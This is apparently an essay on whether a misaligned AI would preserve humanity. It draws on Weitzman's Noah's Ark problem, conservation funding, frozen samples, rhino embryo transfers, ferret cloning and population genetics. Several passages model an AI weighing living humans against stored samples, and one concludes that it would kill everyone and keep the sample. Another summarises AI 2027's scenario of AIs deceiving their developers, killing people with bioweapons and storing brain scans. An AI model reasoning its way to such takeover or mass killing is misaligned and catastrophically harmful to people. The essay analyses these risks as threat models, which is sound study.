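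Under the best policy, Noah gives the favoured species as much protection as he can and the others as little as possible, with at most one species in between. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019), a post on an economics blog, repeats an example of Weitzman's that goes against most people's instincts. One species has a 99 per cent chance of survival and another has a 1 per cent chance. Noah can add one percentage point to either for the same money, and he should add it to the safer species.

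The reason is that the two species share some genes, which survive if either species does. These shared genes start with a 99.01 per cent chance of surviving. Making the safe species certain to survive raises that chance to 100 per cent, while doubling the other species' chance to 2 per cent raises it only to 99.02 per cent. Either way, the money adds one percentage point to the survival chance of one species' unique genes, so the two options differ only in their effect on the shared genes. The result depends on assumptions, including a constant cost for each extra point of survival.

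Weitzman compares species to libraries whose books are genes, and values a library for the books no other library has. This is a problem for humans, because developers train AIs on an enormous quantity of human writing. An AI that has absorbed most of that writing already holds a large part of what would have made humanity distinctive to it. Humanity's remaining value to it would then lie in whatever people never wrote down and in what they would do next.

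On the other hand, humans might do well on the last part of the formula. When the AI is itself the threat, it can raise their chance of survival from almost zero to almost one by holding back, which takes very little of its resources. Even a small D or U could then give humans a high score. But the rule only ranks candidates for an ark, and doesn't determine how large the ark should be or whether to build one.

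### What people pay to protect

Conservation agencies have occasionally used Weitzman's rule, but they have spent most of their money in other ways. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* (Mammola, Riccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 835 animal projects that the European Union funded between 1992 and 2018 under LIFE, its main programme for nature. Vertebrates received about 970 million euros and invertebrates about 150 million. Europe has some 1,800 known vertebrate species and 130,300 known invertebrate species, so the spending was about 540,000 euros per vertebrate species and 1,150 per invertebrate species, a ratio of 468 to 1.

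Mammola and colleagues then tested whether a species' extinction risk, body size or popularity predicted how many projects it received. They measured popularity by the number of Google searches for the species over ten years. Only popularity was a significant predictor. Most of the projects concerned species that weren't threatened. Some of this may reflect where species live rather than a preference for popular ones, since bears and wolves live in many countries and more teams can apply for money to study them. Large animals also tend to be popular, so the analysis could have missed an effect of size.

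The pattern is similar worldwide. The University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 15,000 projects, worth 1.93 billion dollars over 25 years. Almost 94 per cent of threatened species received nothing, while nearly a third of the money went to species that were not threatened. The seven species of sea turtle received 87 per cent of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand reptile species are threatened. Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species* reports that large-bodied mammals, which make up a third of mammal species, received 86 per cent of the money for mammals.

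Neither survey measured how useful the animals were, but there is some evidence for plants. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *An indicator of the conservation status of useful wild plants* covers wild species that people are known to use, and rates only 2.78 per cent of them as sufficiently conserved. About 3.3 per cent are well conserved in seed banks and gardens, where keeping them is comparatively cheap. Perhaps people neglect future uses, or perhaps they have judged, as Simpson did, that one useful wild plant more or less doesn't matter much. A more consistent steward than humanity would presumably correct the neglect, but it would also agree with Simpson's calculation.

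People protect some species at considerable expense, mostly because they like them. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to acquire a humanlike taste for preserving things, and that such a taste would not help humans much if it did. They argue that people's wish to preserve nature is mixed up with everything else they value. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public attention. Many would be glad to see the end of the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

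The frog also illustrates option value. The mother swallowed her eggs and stopped producing stomach acid until the young were ready to leave, which interested researchers who wanted to treat ulcers. The species clearly had a possible future use, but it disappeared in the 1980s.

An AI's other values would affect how it preserved humans, and nobody knows what those values would be. It might keep humans but change whatever it disliked in them, just as many people would gladly alter the screwworm fly. A wish to preserve humans therefore wouldn't settle what the AI preserved, though this doesn't show that it would want to alter them. If AIs acquire much of their taste from human writing, their taste might be closer to ours than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But people with human tastes bred wolves into lapdogs, so an AI that shared those tastes might still alter humans.

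### In the freezer

People who want only to keep a possible future use often don't keep a living population. Smallpox is the clearest example. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980 and now authorises two laboratories, in Atlanta and Siberia, to hold the virus. Its member states have repeatedly put off destroying these stocks because researchers might need the live virus to test vaccines and drugs. This is an argument from option value, but nobody takes it as a reason to let smallpox circulate. People keep the virus frozen because it might be useful and would be dangerous if released, and a misaligned AI could easily come to see humans in the same way.

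Even the frozen smallpox stock may be easier to replace than it once was. In 2018 Canadian researchers described rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA bought from a company. If someone could do the same with smallpox from its published genome, destroying the last samples would no longer be irreversible, and there would be less reason to keep them.

Seeds also store well. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, keeps duplicates for other seed banks at about −18°C. One depositor was ICARDA, an agricultural research centre whose seed bank near Aleppo held wheat, barley and lentils adapted to dry land. War in Syria cut its staff off from the bank. In 2015 ICARDA made the first withdrawal in the vault's history, about 38,000 samples, and took out more in 2017 and 2019. Its staff grew the seeds in Lebanon and Morocco to rebuild the collection,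 and sent fresh seed back to Svalbard.

Storage worked here as it should, but a seed is unusually easy to store. It contains a complete young plant and its first supply of food, and it needs only soil and water to start growing. ICARDA also had trained people, fields in two safe countries and other farmers' varieties to compare with. The depositors had made their duplicates before the war, while the original collection was still healthy.

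Animals are much harder to preserve. Only two northern white rhinos are alive, Najin and her daughter Fatu, who live under armed guard in Kenya. Space Daily's *Only two northern white rhinos are left, a mother and daughter* (2026) explains that both have diseased reproductive tracts, which vets often find in female rhinos that haven't bred for a long time, and that neither can carry a calf. The last male, Sudan, died in 2018. BioRescue, a consortium of scientists and wildlife agencies, has frozen sperm from several dead bulls, and Fatu still produces eggs.

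Vets have collected eggs from Fatu more than twenty times, and a laboratory in Italy fertilises them with the thawed sperm. By April 2026 this had produced 39 embryos, all from Fatu's eggs. Three collections from Najin yielded no embryos. Because neither female can carry a pregnancy, BioRescue places the embryos in southern white rhinos, a closely related subspecies with about 20,000 animals in South Africa.

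By the same month the team had transferred six embryos, and none had led to a lasting pregnancy. Three of the attempts took place in the second half of 2025, according to BioRescue (2026), which has since added two southern females that have already had calves. The method can start a pregnancy. In an earlier trial with a southern white rhino embryo, a surrogate called Curra became pregnant, and Max Delbrück Center's *The first successful transfer of a rhino embryo* reports that genetic tests confirmed the male fetus came from the transferred embryo. By then Clostridia bacteria had killed Curra within an hour of her falling ill, according to IFLScience's *New embryo created from last surviving members*. It also points out that human IVF took more than 100 attempts before it succeeded, so six failures don't prove that the rhino programme will fail.

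Governments are nevertheless building more freezers. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) describes a plan by the US Fish and Wildlife Service and the company Colossal Biosciences to store tissue, reproductive cells and complete genomes from over 2,300 threatened species. The number of species on the American list has grown by 300 per cent since 1985, and the money available for each has fallen by about half. The agency's director presents the freezers as a complement to other conservation, but they could become a substitute for it, because storing samples doesn't require setting aside land or risk angering ranchers.

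### What a sample leaves out

Frozen cells keep an animal's genome but nothing it learned. The genome is sometimes enough to bring back a gene variant that the living population has lost, as cloned black-footed ferrets have shown. A northern white rhino calf born while Najin and Fatu are alive could grow up with its own kind, but one born later would have only southern white rhinos to learn from. Northern and southern white rhinos probably have similar social lives, so the loss might be small. It would be far larger for a species whose groups have their own traditions. Even captive animals raised with their own kind often do badly after release.

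A calf also needs gut microbes to digest grass. It picks these up from its mother and surroundings, and a vial of sperm contains none of them. Above all, the calf needs a mother to carry it. BioRescue can look for one among 20,000 southern white rhinos, which are close relatives. If that subspecies had died out too, the same 39 embryos would be much less useful.

Humans would be easier to restore than rhinos in some ways and harder in others. Doctors already routinely use frozen embryos to produce children, but they have a woman to carry each child and a family to bring it up. If an AI killed everyone and kept the embryos, it would have to build artificial wombs and then raise children whom no human had ever spoken to. Unlike rhinos, humans would leave books and recordings that the AI could use to teach them. This first generation would still have no parents or neighbours, and the AI would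 have chosen everything they learned.

A sufficiently detailed brain scan might keep a person's memories, skills and friendships, which an embryo can't, and a set of scans might keep a community. Nobody can yet make a working mind from a scan, and even the best scan might leave out something important. However perfect the copy is, the person experiences nothing and does nothing while the scan is stored and not running.

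### Living or stored

In the waiting model, an AI had to choose between keeping humans and destroying them. Storage gives it a third option. Let p be the probability that humans turn out to be useful and V what they would then be worth to the AI. Keeping a living population costs k, after subtracting the value of anything useful that people produce in the meantime. Keeping a sample costs s. Restoring humans from the sample costs r and yields a population worth a fraction f of the original, where f is the fidelity of the restoration.

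An AI that keeps living people can expect pV − k. One that keeps a sample can expect p(fV − r) − s, provided that restoration is worth doing at all, meaning that fV is greater than r. Living people are therefore the better choice only when

p((1 − f)V + r) > k − s.

The left side is what the AI saves, on average, by having the originals. It avoids the cost of a restoration and the loss of value if the restoration is imperfect. The right side is the extra cost of keeping people alive in the meantime.

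This example measures resources and value in billionths of the AI's whole future. Redwood Research's estimates suggest that k, for keeping people alive, is about 1 and that s, for uploads, is about 0.001. If restoring humans would take 0.1, useful humans would be worth 1,000 (a millionth of the AI's future), and fidelity is 99 per cent, then the left side is p × 10.1 and the right side is 0.999. The AI should therefore keep living people only if it thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that they will be useful.

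If the AI could not store a sample, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future use would be enough to justify keeping people alive. With a sample, the chance has to be a hundred times higher, although the AI values humans just as much. The sample is worth keeping if the chance is greater than about one in a million. So if the chance is between one in a million and one in ten, an AI that reasons like this kills everyone and preserves the sample.

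| Fidelity of restoration | Smallest chance of usefulness that justifies keeping living people |
|---|---|
| No usable sample | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 500 |
| 90 per cent | 1 in 100 |
| 99 per cent | 1 in 10 |
| 99.9 per cent | 9 in 10 |
| 100 per cent | No chance is high enough |

Almost everything depends on fidelity, which the AI measures by its own purposes. If it wants human genomes or an understanding of how the visual system works, a good sample might give it everything it needs. If it wants to see what a free civilisation does over the next thousand years, a restored population raised by the AI might be a poor replacement. A person would probably say that the most important thing was lost in both cases, but that loss affects f only if the AI cares about it.

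The AI might also be unsure how well restoration works. If it thinks a fidelity of 50 per cent and one of 99 per cent are equally likely, the formula uses their average, and the threshold falls from one in ten to about one in 255. Doubt about restoration from frozen material therefore favours keeping people alive. The rhino programme gives some reason for doubt, since BioRescue had the sperm and the eggs and still has no calf. A careful steward would keep its living population until it had restored somebody successfully. But it could run that test on a few people, and once it succeeded, the steward would no longer need the others for this purpose.

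Any danger from living people is a reason to keep only samples, which can't build a rival AI or sabotage a power station. In the waiting model, a one in a million risk that humans make the AI lose everything would add 1,000 units to k, which is as much as people would be worth in this example if the AI were certain to need them. People reasoned similarly about smallpox, keeping the virus only in laboratories after eradicating the disease.

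### Stored humans in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which a steward makes roughly this choice. In its race ending, an American company learns that its AI, Agent-4, may be working against it, but keeps using it because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. The American and Chinese AIs later strike a bargain and design a new system, Consensus-1, which serves the AIs that designed it, although officials on both sides believe it will serve everyone.

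For a while people live extremely well. Consensus-1 cures most diseases and ends poverty, and it waits a long time before acting so that it can be certain of success. By early 2030 its factories have filled the zones that governments set aside for them. It expands around people for about three months, until they are too much in the way. Then it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

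Robots scan the victims' brains and keep the copies for study or possible revival. Some years later, a memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, with brain scans where these seem worthwhile. In the formula, k has risen because people occupy land that the AI wants, while s is close to zero and the AI presumably trusts its ability to restore people. The AI could make this choice without thinking humans worthless, as long as it thought the scans were nearly as good as living people.

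The scenario also contains living creatures that resemble humans, but are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". The AI has bred them to sit in something like offices, where they look at reports of its progress and approve enthusiastically. They satisfy drives left over from Agent-4's training, when people rewarded it for work that impressed them. The AI does have a taste for something human and spends resources on it, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but that taste is for approval, which the creatures supply more reliably than people did.

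The scenario's writers describe it as one of many possible futures, and they wrote another ending in which humans stay in control. It is a story, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows how the stored scans could lose their value after the killing ends. Every creature the AI breeds to do what it wanted from humans is another substitute for them, which lowers V and therefore the chance that anyone in the memory bank will be woken.

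## How much genetic variation would a kept human population lose?

An AI that kept living people could still lose much of their genetic variation to drift. Geneticists can estimate the loss from how many people have children and how long the group stays small.

### How quickly drift removes variation

Imagine N people who all have the same chance of becoming parents. Together they carry 2N copies of any given gene. Now pick two copies at random from the next generation. With probability 1/(2N), both come from the same parental copy, so they are identical. Otherwise they come from two different parental copies, which differ with a probability equal to the parents' heterozygosity. Each generation therefore multiplies heterozygosity by 1 − 1/(2N), and after t generations the share that remains is

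share kept = (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one. It replaces N because real people don't all have the same chance of becoming parents. The formula assumes that Ne stays constant and that nobody joins from outside, and it ignores new mutations, which add little variation over a few dozen generations.

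If a human generation lasts 27 years, a thousand years is about 37 generations. Over that time, a population with an effective size (Ne) of 50 would keep 0.99^37, or about 69 per cent, of its original heterozygosity. An Ne of 500 would keep about 96 per cent, and an Ne of 10,000 would keep 99.8 per cent. Losing half takes roughly 1.4 × Ne generations, or nearly 19,000 years for an Ne of 500.

Variants can also disappear at the very beginning, because none of the founders carries them. If a variant makes up a fraction p of all the copies of a gene in humanity, a randomly chosen copy is something else with probability 1 − p. N founders bring 2N copies, so the chance that they miss the variant altogether is

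chance of missing it = (1 − p)^(2N)

Fifty founders carry 100 copies of a gene, so the probability that they all lack a variant with a frequency of 1 per cent is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

| Founders, and effective size afterwards | Heterozygosity left after 1,000 years | Chance that the founders miss a 1 per cent variant | Chance that they miss a 0.1 per cent variant | Chance that they miss a 0.01 per cent variant |
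|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69 per cent | 37 per cent | 90 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 500 | 96 per cent | 1 in 23,000 | 37 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 10,000 | 99.8 per cent | Practically zero | Practically zero | 14 per cent |

A population can keep nearly all its heterozygosity while losing most of its rare variants. Fifty founders start with about 99 per cent of humanity's heterozygosity, because two randomly chosen copies of a gene seldom include a rare variant, but they lack most of the variants with a frequency of one in a thousand. Most human variants are at least that rare. Many of them do nothing or cause disease, but a few are valuable. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that about one in 40 Black Americans in a long-running heart study had a disabled copy of the gene PCSK9, and that these carriers had 88 per cent less coronary heart disease than Black participants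 without one. Drug companies then developed cholesterol medicines that imitate the effect. The disabled copies are much rarer in most other populations, so fifty people chosen at random from the whole world would probably not have one.

The founders' origins also matter. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated in 1972 that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation exists within any single population. Fifty people from one city would therefore keep most of humanity's heterozygosity but hardly any of the variants that occur only on other continents.

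A population loses much less genetic variation by starting small than by staying small. If fifty people double their numbers every generation, they will only ever lose about 2 per cent of their heterozygosity, because their descendants soon become too numerous for drift to have much effect. Zoos can't let their animals multiply like this because they run out of space. An AI could let people do so, but it might not want to.

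Drift is therefore a serious problem only if the steward keeps few people and prevents them from multiplying. If half of humanity, or even just a million people, survived a takeover, drift would remove almost none of their genetic variation in a thousand years.

### Why the head count is misleading

A group of 500 people usually has an effective size well below 500. Some of them are too old to have more children, and others never have any. An uneven sex ratio makes matters worse, since half of every child's genes come from a father. With M breeding males and F breeding females,

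Ne = 4MF/(M + F)

The giant tortoises of Española, in the Galápagos, were down to 12 females and 3 males when people took them into captivity. The formula gives those 15 animals an effective size of 9.6. Milinkovitch, Kanitz and colleagues used DNA tests to match offspring to their parents in *Recovery of a nearly extinct Galápagos tortoise despite minimal genetic variation* (2012). Some of the 15 had produced far more offspring than others, which reduced the effective size to between 5.5 and 7.9, depending on when the team took the samples.

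Unequal family sizes reduce the effective population size, Ne, in any species. For N parents in a population of constant size, Ne is about (4N − 2)/(V + 2), where V is the variance in the number of children. If family sizes vary only by chance, V is about 2 and Ne is close to N. If a few people have most of the children, V rises and Ne falls. If every parent has exactly two children, V is zero and Ne is almost 2N, so a steward could nearly double the effective size of a population without adding anyone.

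Temporary crashes also lower Ne sharply. A population with 1,000 breeders in each of four generations and 50 in a fifth has an average effective size of about 208, because the long-run figure is a harmonic mean, which gives the smallest generations the most weight. For the same reason, the eight billion people alive today have roughly the genetic variation that geneticists would expect from a steady population of about 10,000. Their ancestors were few for a very long time, and mutation has not had time to add the variation expected in a population this large.

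*Effective population sizes and adaptive genetic variation in a captive bird population* (Athrey, Faust and colleagues, 2018) describes a long series of population crashes in a flock of red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken. The flock descended from 119 wild birds brought from India to the United States around 1961. Hatcheries released some 10,000 birds for hunters over the next decade, but nearly all of them and their descendants died out. One surviving line shrank to eight adults in 1971 and then spent almost four decades with an owner who never had more than 20 breeding birds. A Texas colony began with five of their descendants and grew to 27. Athrey and colleagues tested 90 sites around the colony's immune genes where chickens can differ, and only 38 per cent showed any variation.

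In a 1995 survey of wildlife, Richard Frankham found that effective population size (Ne) averaged about a tenth of the head count. The ratio would be higher in a human population where people had fairly equal numbers of children, but a steward that wanted an Ne of 500 would still need to keep well over 500 people.

### What inbreeding does to health

In a small population, parents increasingly share ancestors, so a child can inherit the same ancestral copy of a gene from both sides. Most people carry several harmful variants that have little effect as long as the other copy of the gene works, but a child who inherits two harmful copies has no working one. Inbreeding depression is the resulting loss of health and fertility in the offspring of related parents.

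The drift formula also gives the amount of inbreeding, because the average chance that a person's two copies of a gene descend from the same founding copy equals the share of heterozygosity lost. For the child of first cousins, this chance is 6.25 per cent. A population with an Ne of 50 reaches that average after six or seven generations, or about 175 years. After a thousand years the average is 31 per cent, more than the 25 per cent for a child of a brother and sister.

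Alan Bittles and Michael Black estimated in 2010 that cousin marriage adds about 3.5 percentage points to a child's risk of dying. If the risk rose in proportion to inbreeding, children born in the population of 50 after a thousand years would face an extra 17 percentage points of risk. That is probably too high, because inbreeding that builds up over many generations gives natural selection time to remove the worst variants, and good medicine would save many of the children. But the figure covers only deaths, and inbreeding also reduces fertility.

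Drift can make a rare genetic disease common. Around 1775, a typhoon and the famine that followed left about 20 people alive on Pingelap, a Pacific atoll. One of them apparently carried a variant that causes complete colour blindness and painful sensitivity to bright light in anyone with two copies. Between 4 and 10 per cent of people on Pingelap have the condition, compared with about one in 30,000 elsewhere.

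The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, show a milder effect. They descend from fewer than 90 ancestors, and in 1999 Carole Ober and colleagues found that the most inbred women took longer to conceive. But Hutterite women in the mid-twentieth century had about ten children each, so the community still grew very quickly. Having few founders can therefore measurably reduce a human population's fertility without putting it in danger of dying out.

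Biologists have also reversed inbreeding depression in a wild population. By the early 1990s only 20 to 25 Florida panthers, a local form of puma, were left. Many had heart defects or undescended testicles, and they were having fewer young. In 1995 managers released eight females from Texas. *A Road Map for 21st Century Genetic Restoration* (Wisely, Ryder and colleagues, 2015) reports that the defects became less common and that the population grew to between 100 and 160.

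This helped because the Texan pumas had lost different variants. A steward that kept humans in many small, separate groups could prevent most of the harm by occasionally moving a person between them. Conservation geneticists often suggest one migrant per generation as a minimum. A steward that kept only one small group could get new variants only from frozen samples.

### How many are enough

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed what became known as the 50/500 rule. He suggested that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to preserve its ability to evolve. The number 50 came from livestock breeders, who found that their animals could tolerate about a 1 per cent increase in inbreeding per generation, which is the rate expected at an effective size of 50 (1/(2 × 50)).

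Franklin chose 500 so that mutation would replace the variation that drift removes. For a trait such as body size, drift removes 1/(2Ne) of the inherited variation each generation. Franklin assumed that mutation adds inherited variation each generation equal to about a thousandth of the variation caused by the environment. With an Ne of 500, gains and losses balance when inheritance and environment each account for half of the trait's variation, which is plausible for many traits.

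Russell Lande argued in 1995 that the second number should be about 5,000, because perhaps nine in ten new mutations are too harmful to be of use. In 2014 Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook proposed doubling both original numbers, to 100 and 1,000. They estimated that wild populations need an Ne of at least 100 to lose no more than a tenth of their fitness over five generations. Franklin and others replied that the evidence didn't justify the change. All of these numbers are rough guides, not thresholds below which a population suddenly collapses.

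A steward could meet any of these thresholds with a tiny fraction of humanity. Even if the effective population size were only a tenth of the head count, Lande's threshold of 5,000 would require 50,000 people, or about one in 160,000 of those now alive.

Zoos have a more modest goal of keeping 90 per cent of the source population's heterozygosity for 100 years. The drift formula gives the effective population size (Ne) needed to meet it. Mice may go through 200 generations in a century, so a zoo would need an Ne of about 950. Humans go through fewer than four, so an Ne of about 18 would be enough. A steward could therefore meet the zoo standard with very few people. But a population that lost a tenth of its remaining heterozygosity every century would keep only about 35 per cent of the original after ten centuries.

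The standard suits zoos because they hope to return animals to the wild within a few decades. A steward with no plan to release its humans would need a much longer period, and the required Ne rises in proportion to the length of that period. To keep 90 per cent of genetic variation for a thousand years, it would need an Ne of about 176.

### Choosing who breeds

Zoo managers can preserve more genetic variation in a small population by giving breeding priority to animals with low mean kinship. Mean kinship, averaged over all the animals, equals the share of the source population's heterozygosity that the zoo population has lost, so managers try to minimize it.

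In *Inbreeding and selection shape genomic diversity in captive populations*, Willoughby, Ivy and colleagues (2017) tested the method on white-footed mice descended from 20 animals trapped in an Illinois bog in 2001. They divided each founding pair's offspring among six groups and bred 20 pairs per group each generation, for up to 20 generations. They chose breeders by lowest mean kinship in two groups, and at random while avoiding pairs of close relatives in two more. In the last two they chose the calmest mice, judged by how much each one gnawed its cage bars and did flips at night.

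According to the pedigrees, choosing breeders by mean kinship gave an effective population size of 40.6, against 28.2 for random choice and 24.0 for choosing calm mice. One of the calm groups bred so poorly that it died out after nine generations. Across the experiment, litters became smaller and fewer pups survived as inbreeding rose.

Mean kinship showed less advantage in the mice's DNA than in their pedigrees. Willoughby and colleagues examined over 5,000 sites in the genome and found only small differences in heterozygosity between the three methods. Their DNA-based estimates of Ne were 115.8 for mean kinship and 75.3 for random choice, which correspond to keeping about 92 and 88 per cent of the heterozygosity over 19 generations. Mean kinship did preserve noticeably more at the sites that selection in captivity had affected. The overall advantage was modest partly because a pedigree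 records only who an animal's parents were. Chance determines which of a parent's two copies each pup inherits, so the pedigree becomes a poorer guide with each generation.

For humans, the method would mean that the AI decided who had children with whom. In the mouse pedigrees, the method raised the effective population size by about 44 per cent compared with random choice. A steward could get the same improvement by keeping 58 breeding adults instead of 40 and letting them choose their own partners. Since keeping people would take so few of an AI's resources, genetic drift alone would be a weak reason to choose their partners for them.

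Planned breeding can also raise heterozygosity without adding any variants. India's programme for the pygmy hog began in 1996 with six wild-caught animals and later took in four more. Managers paired hogs that were as unrelated as possible. In *Genetic effects of long-term captive breeding on the endangered pygmy hog*, Purohit, Manu and colleagues (2021) found that the heterozygosity of individual hogs rose by more than a third compared with the founders and their first young. A hog whose parents are less closely related tends to inherit two different variants of more of its genes. Over the same generations, the hogs' mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit only from their mothers, became less diverse.

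The males with higher heterozygosity also fathered fewer young. Purohit and colleagues suggest that the founders may have come from groups adapted to slightly different places, and that interbreeding broke up combinations of genes that worked well together. The result comes from only about a dozen males, so it may not hold in a larger sample, but it is a reason not to treat heterozygosity as a direct measure of health.

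### The black-footed ferret

The black-footed ferret of the North American prairie is a clear example of these losses and of the attempt to reverse them. It depends on prairie dogs, which are burrowing rodents, for food and for the tunnels it lives in. Ranchers and government agencies poisoned prairie dogs for much of the twentieth century, and the ferrets disappeared with them. By 1979 biologists thought the species was extinct.

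Two years later, a ranch dog brought home a dead ferret near Meeteetse, Wyoming, and biologists traced it to a colony of over a hundred. Canine distemper and plague struck the colony in 1985. ECOticias' *Un perro de rancho llevó a casa un hurón de patas negras* (2026) reports that the first six ferrets rescuers caught died of distemper in captivity. Rescuers then caught 18 more, the last of them a male named Scarface in February 1987. None of the captive ferrets had bred successfully in 1986, perhaps because the only two males were too young. Scarface and one of the females produced six kits in 1987.

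Only seven of the 18 ferrets, three males and four females, left descendants in the breeding programme. Wisely and colleagues compiled the losses at each stage. The species had already lost 30 to 50 per cent of its genetic diversity as its populations disappeared over the previous century. The seven founders carried 70 to 85 per cent of what remained at Meeteetse. More than 25 years of breeding by mean kinship then preserved 86 per cent of the founders' diversity. The measurements aren't strictly comparable, but multiplying them suggests that the captive ferrets have 30 to 51 per cent of the species' original diversity.

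Most of the loss happened before the breeding programme could prevent it. The last drop, from 100 to 86 per cent, is about what the drift formula gives for an effective population size of 66 over 20 generations. Good management worked, but it could only preserve the variation the seven founders carried.

The ferrets show some signs of inbreeding depression. Fewer females give birth after mating, fewer males have normal sperm, and some tests suggest weaker immunity. Wisely and colleagues caution that nobody has separated the effects of genes from those of living conditions in captivity. Goergen reports in *Second-chance conservation* that scientists have seen no birth defects.

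The managers tried to recover some variation with semen stored from early males, which produced eight kits after being frozen for 10 to 20 years. But *Evolving conservation* (vonHoldt, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that the founders' frozen sperm improved diversity by only 0.2 per cent, because the population already had most of those males' genes.

Willa, a black-footed ferret from the wild, died in 1988 without leaving descendants, but staff at San Diego Zoo's Frozen Zoo kept her skin cells in cold storage. *Black-Footed Ferret Genetic Rescue*, a page by Revive & Restore, the non-profit that led her cloning, reports that her genome has nearly three times the genetic diversity of the living population. To clone her, scientists removed the nucleus from a domestic ferret's egg and fused the egg with one of Willa's cells. They placed the embryo in a domestic ferret, which carried it to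 term.

The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020. She never bred because vets had to remove her womb after she developed a disorder in it. Two more clones, Noreen and Antonia, were born in May 2023. Antonia mated with a male, Urchin, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) announced that two of her three kits had survived. The surviving kits, Sibert and Red Cloud, were the first ferrets with eight founders in their pedigree instead of seven.

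In the summer of 2025 the two clones and Antonia's offspring had four more litters totaling 12 kits, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *A New Generation Begins*. By then Elizabeth Ann and Noreen had died. ECOticias reports that after those births, 15 breeding ferrets carried some of Willa's genes.

Cloning Willa succeeded in bringing back variants that no living ferret had, but it took a good deal of luck and help. Each kit inherits only half of its mother's genome, so two kits together can be expected to carry about three quarters of it, and Willa's line needs many descendants to preserve the rest. The clones also have the mitochondria of the domestic ferrets that supplied the eggs. Females pass these on, so only male descendants such as Red Cloud can give the population Willa's genes without the domestic mitochondria. Like the rhino programme, the procedure depended on a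 common, closely related species, here for eggs as well as wombs.

The ferrets face plague as well as genetic problems. Managers returned them to Meeteetse in 2016, but plague cut the population to a single known animal by 2020. Managers released 18 more in 2022, and plague returned the next year. Surveyors searched the area for a couple of hundred hours in August 2026 and found none, as Koshmrl (2026) reports in *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse*. About 300 ferrets live in the wild elsewhere. Willa's genes may help their descendants in the long run, but nothing suggests that those genes protect against plague.

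### Species that recovered with little variation

Some populations have done well after losing far more genetic variation than the ferrets did. People took the last 15 Española tortoises, only three of them male, into captivity after whalers had eaten most of the species and goats had stripped the island of plants. Although the population's effective size was below 8, the breeding programme produced over 1,700 young. The national park released them on the island, and hunters removed the goats. Milinkovitch and colleagues found that none of the tortoises they sampled on the island in 1994 had hatched there, but 24 per cent of those sampled in 2007 had.

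Hunters had reduced the northern elephant seal to perhaps a few dozen animals by the 1890s. There are now over 200,000, with very little genetic variation. Purohit and colleagues mention the foxes of San Nicolas Island in California, which have almost none and seem no less fit despite this.

These cases show that populations can survive with little genetic variation, but they are weaker evidence that low variation is harmless. Biologists can't study populations that died out before anyone noticed them, so the known cases are disproportionately survivors. Some of these populations may also have lost their most harmful variants during earlier declines. The Española tortoises seem to have gone through several crashes, some before humans reached the islands, which might have made them more tolerant of the latest one.

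The tortoises have also had very little time to suffer. They take about 25 years to start breeding, so four decades of captivity and release amount to fewer than two generations. With an Ne of 7.9, a population loses only about 6 per cent of its founders' heterozygosity in one generation, but over 90 per cent in 37 generations. The tortoises' recovery so far is therefore evidence only about the start of a very long process. A human population would change just as slowly, so a steward that checked its health after fifty years would learn little about the next thousand years.

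Population growth can hide inbreeding depression. A population with plenty of food and few enemies may grow while producing fewer healthy young than it would without inbreeding. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, a 2025 review, notes that biologists have documented this in reintroduced populations. The pink pigeon of Mauritius recovered from fewer than 10 birds to several hundred, but *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* describes long stretches of its genome in which both copies are identical, many harmful variants, and a susceptibility to a parasitic disease. The danger usually appears when conditions change, for instance when a new infection arrives and no animal has a variant that resists it.

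A kept human population could look healthy for the same reason. The steward would presumably supply its food and medicine, which would hide much of the harm for as long as the supply continued. A population that depends on care in this way is harder to release, even if the steward later wants to release it.

### The smallest human settlement

Spacecraft designers' estimates of how few people could found a lasting society range from about a hundred to tens of thousands. In 2002 the anthropologist John Moore suggested a crew of about 160 for a 200-year voyage, or half as many if the crew accepted rules such as having children late. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that a voyage of about 150 years would need between 14,000 and 44,000 people. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a much longer voyage, 6,300 years to the planet Proxima Centauri b, and concluded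 that 98 people were enough.

Moore disagrees with Marin and Beluffi largely because they were trying to prevent different things. Moore wanted every young adult to be able to find a partner who wasn't a close relative. Marin and Beluffi wanted the crew never to die out, and assumed it would obey strict limits on who could have children, with whom, and how many. When they started with 25 couples and banned all inbreeding, about half the simulated crews died out.

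Smith wanted the travellers to arrive in good health and with much of humanity's genetic variation, and he allowed for a disaster such as an epidemic that might kill a large part of the crew on the way. Protecting heterozygosity from drift would take fewer people than he proposed, because an effective size of 98 would still preserve about 97 per cent of it over five generations. Most of the extra people are there to preserve rare variants and to insure against catastrophe.

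Jean-Marc Salotti estimated in 2020 that a settlement on Mars would need 110 people to do all the work of staying alive, from producing oxygen to making tools. His estimate did not account for genetics, and it is close to Marin and Beluffi's 98 only by coincidence.

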